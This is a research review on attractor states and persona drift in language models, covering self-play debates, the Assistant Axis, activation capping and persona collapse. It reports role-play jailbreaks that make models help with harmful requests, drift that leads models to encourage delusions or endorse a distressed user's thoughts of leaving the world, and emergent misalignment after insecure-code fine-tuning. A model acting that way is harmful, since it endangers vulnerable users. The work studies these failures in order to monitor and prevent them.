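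In a related test, a simulated user typed only "hi" at every turn. Such input is close to the steady, neutral input that Khona and Fiete require before they treat a circuit as effectively autonomous. Mythos Preview's replies expressed puzzlement for about seven turns, then the model usually invented a story or a game and escalated it for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The stories differed between runs but followed much the same course, so whether the runs converge depends on whether a researcher measures their content or their overall course.

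### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates between models on topics such as zoos and the death penalty, with one side in favour and the other against. The two sides were either the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). The researchers used a separate network to convert each reply into a text embedding, a vector of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. To remove the effect of the topic, they subtracted the average embedding of all replies on that topic.

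They call the region that contains a model's final replies in self-play an "attractor-like basin", which is a loose use of the word. To measure how far apart these regions are, let $s_{A,i}$ be the final embedding of model $A$ on topic $i$, $\mu_A$ the average of these embeddings, and $W(A)$ their average squared distance from $\mu_A$. The basin separation score is

$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = \frac{\min_{B\neq A}\ \text{average of } \lVert s_{A,i}-s_{B,j}\rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

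where the average runs over all pairs of final replies from $A$ and $B$. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as separation, but the score can't fall below 1. Expanding the squares gives

$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B)}{W(A)} + \frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

with $B$ as the nearest model. Two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, which means that another model's replies were on average closer to their centre than their own replies were.

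For Nemotron, whose nearest neighbour is Gemini Flash, the three terms are 1, 0.19 and 0.31. The last term is several times larger than chance would produce with 20 topics, so the two centres do differ. Models therefore have their own average end points, but their replies are widely scattered around them. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, was only 0.07 in a two-dimensional projection. A classifier that identifies the model from its final reply on a topic not used in training would be a clearer test.

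Debates on different topics did not generally converge either. In five of the eight models, the embeddings for different topics were more spread out at the last turn than at the first.

Two controls support the finding that the end points depend on the model. When both sides had the neutral role of "discussant", the models still moved towards different regions, so the assigned positions were not the cause. Selected debates also ended in similar regions when they were repeated with three random seeds. Both comparisons rely on plots of two dimensions, which can hide differences in the other 382.

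### How far one model pulls another

In mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured how far a model moves from its own end point towards its partner's. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two models' self-play end points on a topic, and $m$ the end point of $A$ when it debates $B$. The pull on $A$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

For example, if $s_A = (0,0)$, $s_B = (4,0)$ and $m = (1,2)$, the pull is 4/16, or 0.25. Model $A$ has moved a quarter of the way towards its partner's end point and 2 units sideways.

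The average pull on a model ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. When Nemotron debated Claude Haiku, the pull on Nemotron was 0.54 higher than the pull on Haiku. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku is a strong attractor for other models and that GPT-4.1 nano is easy to influence.

However, a positive pull can occur without any influence. Three unrelated vectors in many dimensions tend to be about equally far apart, and for three equally distant points $\alpha$ is exactly 0.5. The sideways movement is then 0.87 times the distance between the self-play end points. Gemini Flash, Grok and Nemotron had average pulls between 0.52 and 0.59, with sideways movements between 0.87 and 0.89. Those figures could come from ordinary variation between runs, and a model whose end points vary more would look easier to pull. Repeating each self-play debate and using the second run's end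 point in place of $m$ could test this. Haiku's low value is more informative because it means Haiku's final replies stayed closer to its own self-play end points than to its partners'.

The models' replies give better evidence of influence. Another language model scored every reply for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. This comparison averages over whole conversations, so it doesn't depend on the geometry of the end points. In a different setting, Anthropic found that the conversation itself was the main subject in 50% of Haiku 4.5's open-ended conversations with a copy of itself.

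### End state or writing style?

A model with a fixed writing style would also produce clusters. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a topic vector, a style vector and some noise. Subtracting the topic average removes the topic and leaves the style, so replies would cluster by model at every turn, even if the conversation did not tend toward a stable state.

Some evidence suggests that more than a fixed style is involved. In Ko and Geiping's plots, the models separate gradually, whereas a fixed style would separate them from the first reply. The tone of the debates also changed between the first and last three turns, with the average agreement score rising from 0.28 to 0.69 and hedging falling from 0.39 to 0.10. But most models share this drift towards politeness, so it can't explain why their end points differ.

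Researchers could compare the final replies with single answers to the same 20 questions. If the single answers cluster by model just as well, the conversation isn't needed to explain the clustering. Researchers could also let one model take over a debate that another model has already led to its usual end state. The new model's replies should change at once and then stay the same if it only has a different style, but keep moving over several turns if it has an attractor of its own.

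### Exploratory maps from forums

In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) tried to map the end states of a single model, DeepSeek V3. Bricknell gave it 1,000 long conversations from a public dataset and asked it after each one which "part" of it felt most alive. The embeddings of the answers formed five clusters. One was sensual, which is consistent with the dataset, where roughly 20% of the conversations were close to pornographic. A simple classifier predicted the cluster from the original conversation with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

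Bricknell suggests using such predictions to screen out dangerous prompts. A classifier trained to recognise dangerous prompts directly would be the obvious baseline. A commenter on the post pointed out that the clusters may also depend on the unusual question and might not appear with a neutral one. The model gives only one answer per conversation, so the experiment shows how it responds to different contexts but not whether it settles into a stable state.

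In other informal forum experiments, people have tried to prevent an end state. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tend to end up designing systems and protocols, even when they start by discussing climbing. In one conversation whose instructions explicitly forbade this, the copies began normally but had produced a branching decision system by turn 22. With so few runs, this only hints that the tendency is robust. The instruction was also present from the start, so it changed the conditions for the whole conversation rather than briefly disturbing it.

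### Which tests these studies pass

The requirement for a repeating rule is the easiest to meet, since the same models and software produce every reply. Only the paraphrase loops discard the old text, however. The studies differ more in how they vary the start and whether they disturb a running process:

| Study | Different starting points | Push during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase loops | Many sentences, each with its own cycle | Edits after every round |
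| Claude talking to itself | Several open-ended prompts, plus tasks in safety tests | None |
| Self-play debates | 20 topics, two sets of roles, three seeds | None |
| Bricknell's map | 1,000 conversations, one answer each | None |

Ko and Geiping's mixed debates don't count as a push away from a settled state, because the other model takes part from the first turn. Their main result is that late replies differ by model. The Claude conversations come closer to showing convergence, since different openings lead to the same kind of ending. But they stop after 30 turns, so the ending could be metastable, like the phase of mutual thanks before it.

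A direct test would be to insert an ordinary coding question at turn 25 of a conversation that has reached the spiritual phase, then let the copies continue. If they return to spiritual language, the state survives small disturbances. Longer interruptions would show whether there is a boundary beyond which they don't return. The test would also need undisturbed runs of the same conversation for comparison, because Kaplanski's append loops often diverged without any disturbance.

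### Connecting the text to the activations

All these experiments measure text rather than activations, though any theory about a model's activations has to account for the results. In the paraphrase loops, the model starts each round afresh, so one round can affect the next only through the text. The cycle also continues when four models with different weights take turns, so a basin in the activation space of one model can't be the whole explanation.

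To connect a conversation's text to the model's activations, researchers would need to record the activations at a fixed layer after every turn, together with an embedding of the text. They could then check which better predicts how the conversation will end. Researchers studying persona drift already track activations through conversations, along a direction linked to the assistant character. If activations at turn 10, for example, could be used to predict an unwanted end state before the text showed any sign of it, a monitor could use them as an early warning.

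Prediction alone wouldn't show that the activations cause the end state. To test this, researchers could steer the model during a single turn, let the conversation continue, and compare it with an unsteered copy that continues from the same text, the control McKenzie and colleagues used.

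## Personas as stable regions, and persona collapse

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that separates the helpful assistant most users meet from the other characters, or personas, the model can play. They use it to track persona drift, in which a model moves away from its assistant character during a conversation and may begin to encourage a user's delusions.

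### Finding the Assistant Axis

The team studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open models below the frontier, in five steps:

1. Write five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost.
2. Ask the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
3. Have another model judge how fully each response plays the role, and discard those that don't.
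4. Average the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the remaining responses to get a vector for the role.
5. Repeat the procedure with no role, to get a vector for the default Assistant.

The Assistant Axis is the default vector minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. It is close to the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine of more than 0.71 at the middle layer. The default Assistant lies almost at one end of the range of roles along that direction, near the evaluators and consultants, but well inside the range along the other leading directions.

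Between 4 and 19 directions account for 70% of the variation between roles. In ordinary chats, directions of the same kind account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, so this map of personas leaves out most of that variation.

Steering confirms that the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, somewhat like what Claude writes late in conversations with itself.

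A low position on the axis may partly mean that the model is writing fiction, not only that it has moved away from the Assistant character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found SAE features that shift a model between assistant and role-play. Nearly all of them were almost inactive in assistant replies, more active in role-play and most active in stories.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per topic area. The tested models stayed in the Assistant's range when they helped with code or writing. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept a model near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its own experience moved it away.

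Personas may drift more in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves.

Position on the axis moderately predicts harmful behaviour. In one test, the model was assigned a role in the first turn and given a harmful question in the second. Its position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, but distance from that end doesn't determine harm by itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers. To be useful as a monitor, the axis would have to predict harmful answers better than a classifier applied to the first reply.

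### Slow movement, a new basin or a reply to the latest message

A falling curve on the axis could come from three processes. Each message might push the model a little further from where it already is. The model might cross a boundary into another basin and stay there. Or its position might depend only on the latest message, in which case the curve would fall because the user's messages become more extreme.

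Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into text embeddings and used them to predict the model's next position. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply. If each message moved the model by an amount that depended on the message's content, its embedding should predict the change much better.

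A model with no memory of its earlier position could produce both results. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variance in position and the rest is random. If the effects of consecutive messages are correlated at 0.5, the latest message accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the change, because the model was already responding to a similar message one turn earlier.

These figures favour the third explanation but are not conclusive. The simulated user reacts to the model, so each user message also carries information about the conversation so far. Adding the model's previous position to the regression would show whether that position still matters once the message is known.

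Lu and colleagues describe a conversation that seemed to them to reveal an "Assistant attractor". A prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, which moved it far from the Assistant. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and the model returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, the model refused in half of the runs. But requests for explanations generally produce positions near the Assistant, so the new messages may have caused the return, rather than an attractor.

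In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report two small experiments on how a persona lasts from turn to turn, using a conversation in which Qwen comes to speak as a conscious being, a persona they call Aura. In the first experiment, they kept the model near the Assistant only while it was writing. This hardly changed its activations while it read the user's messages. The model therefore has to re-enter the persona each time it writes, rather than occupying it continuously.

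In the second, they shifted the cached keys and values for the model's own earlier replies about 15% towards the Assistant. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and a language model every time with it.

Editing stored activations can therefore change the persona, even when the latest message stays the same. But attention copies the edit into the token the model is currently writing, so the edit works partly as ordinary steering. Without an edit, the text of the conversation determines the stored activations, and the persona may persist because the earlier replies are still in the context.

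A direct test would let a conversation drift and then continue it with neutral messages:

| Explanation | Position after the messages become neutral |
|---|---|
| Response to the latest message | Returns at once |
| Slow movement | Returns gradually; if 80% of the distance carries over each turn, 51% remains after three turns |
| Another basin | Stays away from the Assistant |

### Capping the activations

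Lu and colleagues also built an intervention, activation capping, which prevents an activation from falling below a chosen position on the axis. If $v$ is the axis rescaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the threshold, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Unlike ordinary steering, capping changes an activation only when it falls below a threshold, outside the normal range. With a threshold of 5, an activation at position 2 moves up to 5, and one at position 7 stays where it is. Capping worked best when applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a threshold near the Assistant's average position.

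The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that ask the model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without capping, 65% to 89% of them succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The team used these tests to choose the layers and threshold, so new jailbreaks would give a fairer estimate.

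Capping also helped when the team replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a distressed user spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. The capped model's reply acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays kept the user's original messages, though, so they don't show how a conversation would develop if the user could react to the better replies.

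These results make the axis one of the more useful tools in this field, but they could occur without a basin. Capping keeps one coordinate from falling below a set value, and would work just as well if the model had no tendency to return by itself. Capping also doesn't remove every effect of context. *Social Priors* (2026) found that descriptions of AI users changed how much money Qwen3-32B sent, and the difference was no smaller with capping (2.26) than without it (1.77).

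A much simpler method may be enough for ordinary drift. In *ContextEcho*, adding one short exchange that demonstrated the intended tone largely restored that tone in all 23 models. Replacing the older text with a summary did not reliably restore it. Developers can add such an exchange without access to the activations. A fair comparison with capping would test both methods on the same jailbreaks.

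### The argument for persona regions

Beckmann and Butlin argue that some personas are privileged and sticky regions of activation space. A region is privileged if the model tends to move towards it, and sticky if the model resists leaving it. They are interested in the philosophical question of which parts of a language model could count as separate minds, and personas with natural boundaries would be candidates.

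The argument has three premises. The first is that certain directions control behaviour in almost every context. The main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated questions too. Steering along a single direction can produce or suppress much of this change. The second premise is that such directions form a space with few dimensions, as the role vectors suggest. The third is that this space contains separate regions, and Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for it only partial. They propose three regions:

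| Region | Evidence that it is privileged | Evidence that it is sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Training after the initial text prediction favours this character | The model leaves only under pressure from the conversation |
| "Evil" persona | Training on bad medical advice and on dangerous sports advice shifts models in similar directions | Once a conversation has reached it, steering the model back is difficult |
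| Aura | Training on 600 short answers that claim consciousness also changes other attitudes | Leaving seems to take active pressure |

Much of the evidence that the last two are privileged comes from fine-tuning, which changes the weights. This evidence shows that training finds similar solutions for different tasks, which is a fact about the loss landscape, but it doesn't show that a model with fixed weights moves towards those regions as it runs.

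The evidence for stickiness also has other possible explanations. A model that only responds to the latest message would also stay in the Assistant persona until the messages changed. The difficulty of leaving the "evil" persona is better evidence, because the weights stay fixed during the conversation. But the malicious replies remain in the context and may keep the model in that persona, just as off-topic or mistaken text can lead a model to stay off topic or continue the mistake.

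Personas that a user or developer assigns seem less stable. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies agents that lose the system-level description of their persona but keep the conversation. After an ordinary greeting, one agent began to treat "Paul", its assigned character, as someone else. A self-sustaining persona should have persisted without the description. The agent's return to the ordinary assistant fits the idea that the Assistant is privileged, but the model could equally do this whenever it has no other instructions.

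The main objection, which Beckmann and Butlin discuss themselves, is that persona space may be smooth. Characters might shade into one another without natural boundaries, so any region we draw around Aura would be arbitrary. The small number of dimensions doesn't answer this objection, because even a one-dimensional space can be smooth throughout.

Defenders of the theory answer that many characters are only shallow roles on top of a few deeper personas. For example, a model can play Charles Darwin without changing much in how it represents true and false statements, whereas emergent misalignment changes these representations more broadly. This suggests that some changes go deeper than others, but it doesn't establish a gap between neighbouring personas. Distinguishing roles from personas also makes the theory harder to refute, since its defenders can call any character without a basin a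 role.

Researchers could look for a boundary by presenting the same series of messages in two orders, the first moving gradually from practical questions to claims of consciousness and the second in reverse. If persona space is smooth and the model responds only to the latest message, each message should put the model at the same position in both orders. If there are two basins, the model should stay the Assistant further into the first order and stay Aura further into the second. Slow movement would also make the positions differ between orders, but this difference would shrink if the researchers repeated each message several times before moving on.

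### Does an identity document create an attractor?

Some developers give an agent a long document that describes its identity and load it in every session. Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, tested whether different wordings of such a document lead to similar activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The experiment compared the original Russian document of 609 words, seven paraphrases of it, and seven documents of similar length and structure about other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach. Vasilenko averaged the activations over all tokens of each document and measured the cosine distances:

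| Layer | Between versions of the same identity | Between different identities |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 |
| 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 |
| 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 |

The paper reports effect sizes (Cohen's d) of about 1.9 at each layer, where 0.8 counts as large. These were apparently calculated by dividing the difference between the group means by the spread of all distances together. The usual formula, which divides by the spread within the two groups, gives more than 4. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern, and so did control documents that copied the original's headings and commands but described other agents.

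Similar texts should have similar average activations whether or not anything attracts them, so even strong clustering doesn't prove attraction. Vasilenko accepts this and claims only that the documents lie close together. Paraphrases of a financial analyst's description also clustered, so the effect isn't specific to the original identity.

Another result makes an attractor less likely. The clustering disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token's activation, with distances of 0.234 within the identity and 0.238 between identities at layer 8. If the document had put the model into a stable state before the model began to write, we would most expect to see that state at the last token.

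Vasilenko also gave the model a scientific paper about the identity, without the document itself. At layer 24, this moved the average activation 65% of the way from a neutral prompt to the identity's cluster. But an unrelated paper on protein folding moved it 55% of the way, so most of the movement had nothing to do with the identity.

### Many characters, similar answers

Persona collapse is the loss of differences between characters, but papers use the term for several distinct problems. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use it for simulated populations that are less varied than real ones. They gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation and political views. The models answered a 44-question personality test in character, and the team compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States. It used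 three measures:

- Coverage draws a sphere around each human respondent that reaches a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours. It is the share of spheres that contain at least one simulated persona.
- Uniformity compares distances from random points to the nearest persona, $u$, with distances from sampled personas to their nearest neighbour, $w$. The score is $\sum u/(\sum u+\sum w)$, which is about 0.5 for a random spread and approaches 1 when personas form tight clusters.
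- Complexity estimates the number of dimensions in which neighbouring personas vary, from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. In five dimensions, doubling the distance gives 32 times as many neighbours.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity score | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
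| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

The last two models had special training for role-play. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers are varied and evenly spread but mostly unlike those of real people, so a single measure isn't enough. Adding more personas didn't close the gap for any model.

A skewed output distribution explains some of this collapse. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer, 3, in 84% of cases. But on moral questions, it used the widest range of answers of the eight models, so it can't have a single bland state that draws in every character on every task.

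The models' selective use of the prompt explains more of the collapse and, like the previous explanation, doesn't require an attractor. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits, and most models followed these levels closely. In Qwen3-32B, the average gap between high and low personas was 13.7 standard deviations; psychologists call a gap of 2 huge. Seven of the eight models had a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3, roughly what we would expect if their answers depended mainly on the five trait levels and ignored most other attributes.

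Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, describe a related problem they call persona manifold collapse. When they added education, decision style and background to personas defined by age and gender, the average distance between the personas' activations in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 14.38 to 9.79. With still richer descriptions, it fell below 6. In a marketing test, the simpler personas predicted human responses with 62% accuracy, compared with 51% to 53% for detailed customer profiles.

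The team explains this as interference between attributes and reports that prompt length alone doesn't account for it. "Collapse" here refers to a comparison between prompts. No single persona moves towards the others as the model runs, so the result isn't evidence of attraction either.

### Damage from narrow fine-tuning

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, use the term for damage to a model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and trained control versions on secure code. Each version then played 100 personas and answered 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per question. If $\mu_{pq}$ is persona $p$'s average answer to question $q$ and $\sigma_{pq}$ is the standard deviation of its repeated answers, the two measures are

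$$S = \operatorname{mean}_q\big(\operatorname{SD}_p(\mu_{pq})\big) \qquad\qquad R = \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}$$

Moral susceptibility, $S$, measures how much answers differ between personas, and moral robustness, $R$, measures how consistently the same persona repeats its answer. After training on insecure code, susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%, which means repeated answers varied about four times as much. Robustness also fell by 60% in the controls, so most of that loss came from fine-tuning in general.

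The rise in susceptibility means the personas' average answers moved further apart, which is the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues call collapse. Costa and Vicente still interpret the rise as damage because the answers became cruder. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% in the control.

This polarisation could produce both main results by itself. If two personas normally answer 2 and 3, and training pushes these answers to 0 and 5, the standard deviation between the personas rises from 0.5 to 2.5, which raises susceptibility. A persona that used to alternate between 2 and 3 would now alternate between 0 and 5, which would lower robustness in the same proportion. A more extreme output distribution is a simpler explanation than damage to the personas.

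Costa and Vicente also looked for damage in the activations of one Qwen model. They gave it 1,000 personas and estimated the number of directions in which the activations varied, using the participation ratio

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower than in the original model, about 7 percentage points more than the change in the control. Averaged over all layers, the difference from the control was only half a point.

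The ratio can fall without any loss of distinctions between personas. If the variance is 1 along each of four directions, the ratio is 4. If the variance along one of them grows to 4, the ratio falls to 2.6, although the personas differ as much as before along the other three. A more direct test would be whether a classifier can still identify each persona from its activation.

The damage also isn't a general loss of ability. None of the four models became detectably worse on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without a mistake. The size of the effect may depend heavily on the training, since susceptibility rose by only 4% to 16% with other harmful datasets and gentler training settings.

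### One manner of advice for every situation

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studies models that haven't been assigned a character. A good adviser comforts some people and challenges others, and the paper defines five such ways of advising. Across 1,280 situations from Reddit, human replies varied with the situation, while three frontier models mostly reassured the person.

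Training a model to imitate the human replies made it more varied but worse. Its attempts at support often encouraged bad choices, and its attempts to challenge people often became cynical. In a blinded study with 178 participants, expert raters preferred the original model. The team then compared 13 training methods. The best one first trained the model on replies another model had written using human examples as a guide, then used reinforcement learning with feedback on quality. In a second study with 159 participants, raters expected this version to be more helpful than the original in the long term.

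The models' activations contained information about whether to comfort, challenge or give practical guidance, but their replies didn't reliably reflect it. This fits a learned preference for reassuring replies better than an attractor, because the model writes only one reply per situation and no process is repeated. Steering alone didn't reliably improve the advice, perhaps because changing the manner of a reply doesn't make its content suitable.

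### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether characters converge over a conversation by having a model play 100 characters and asking each one the same neutral questions for 30 turns. After every turn, they would measure how much the characters' answers differ, how far apart their activations are, and how well a classifier can identify each character from its activation. A questionnaire with one answer per question can't show such changes over time.

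The baseline has to allow for an assigned persona losing influence as the dialogue grows. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports this effect and attributes it to recent text outweighing the original description. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token description would receive 10% of it in a context of 2,000 tokens, but only 1% in a context of 20,000. Characters would then become more alike even without an attractor.

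Three interventions would help distinguish between the explanations. The first subtracts the model's average preference for each answer option before it chooses. The second repeats the character's description just before a question. The third steers the model towards a different character for one turn, then stops steering and compares the model with a control, an unsteered copy that continues from the same text.

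| Explanation | Differences between characters over 30 turns | What restores the differences | After the one-turn push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed output distribution | Small from the first answer, though the classifier can identify the characters | Subtracting the average preference | No difference from the unsteered copy |
| Weak use of the prompt | Small from the start, or shrinking as the text grows | Repeating the description | No difference from the unsteered copy |
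| Attractor | Shrinking, even when the description is repeated every turn | Only a push large enough to cross a boundary | Return after a small push, but not after a large one |

Supporting the attractor explanation would require all three results in its row. If repeating the description is enough to keep the characters distinct, developers can fix the problem in the prompt without mapping basins.
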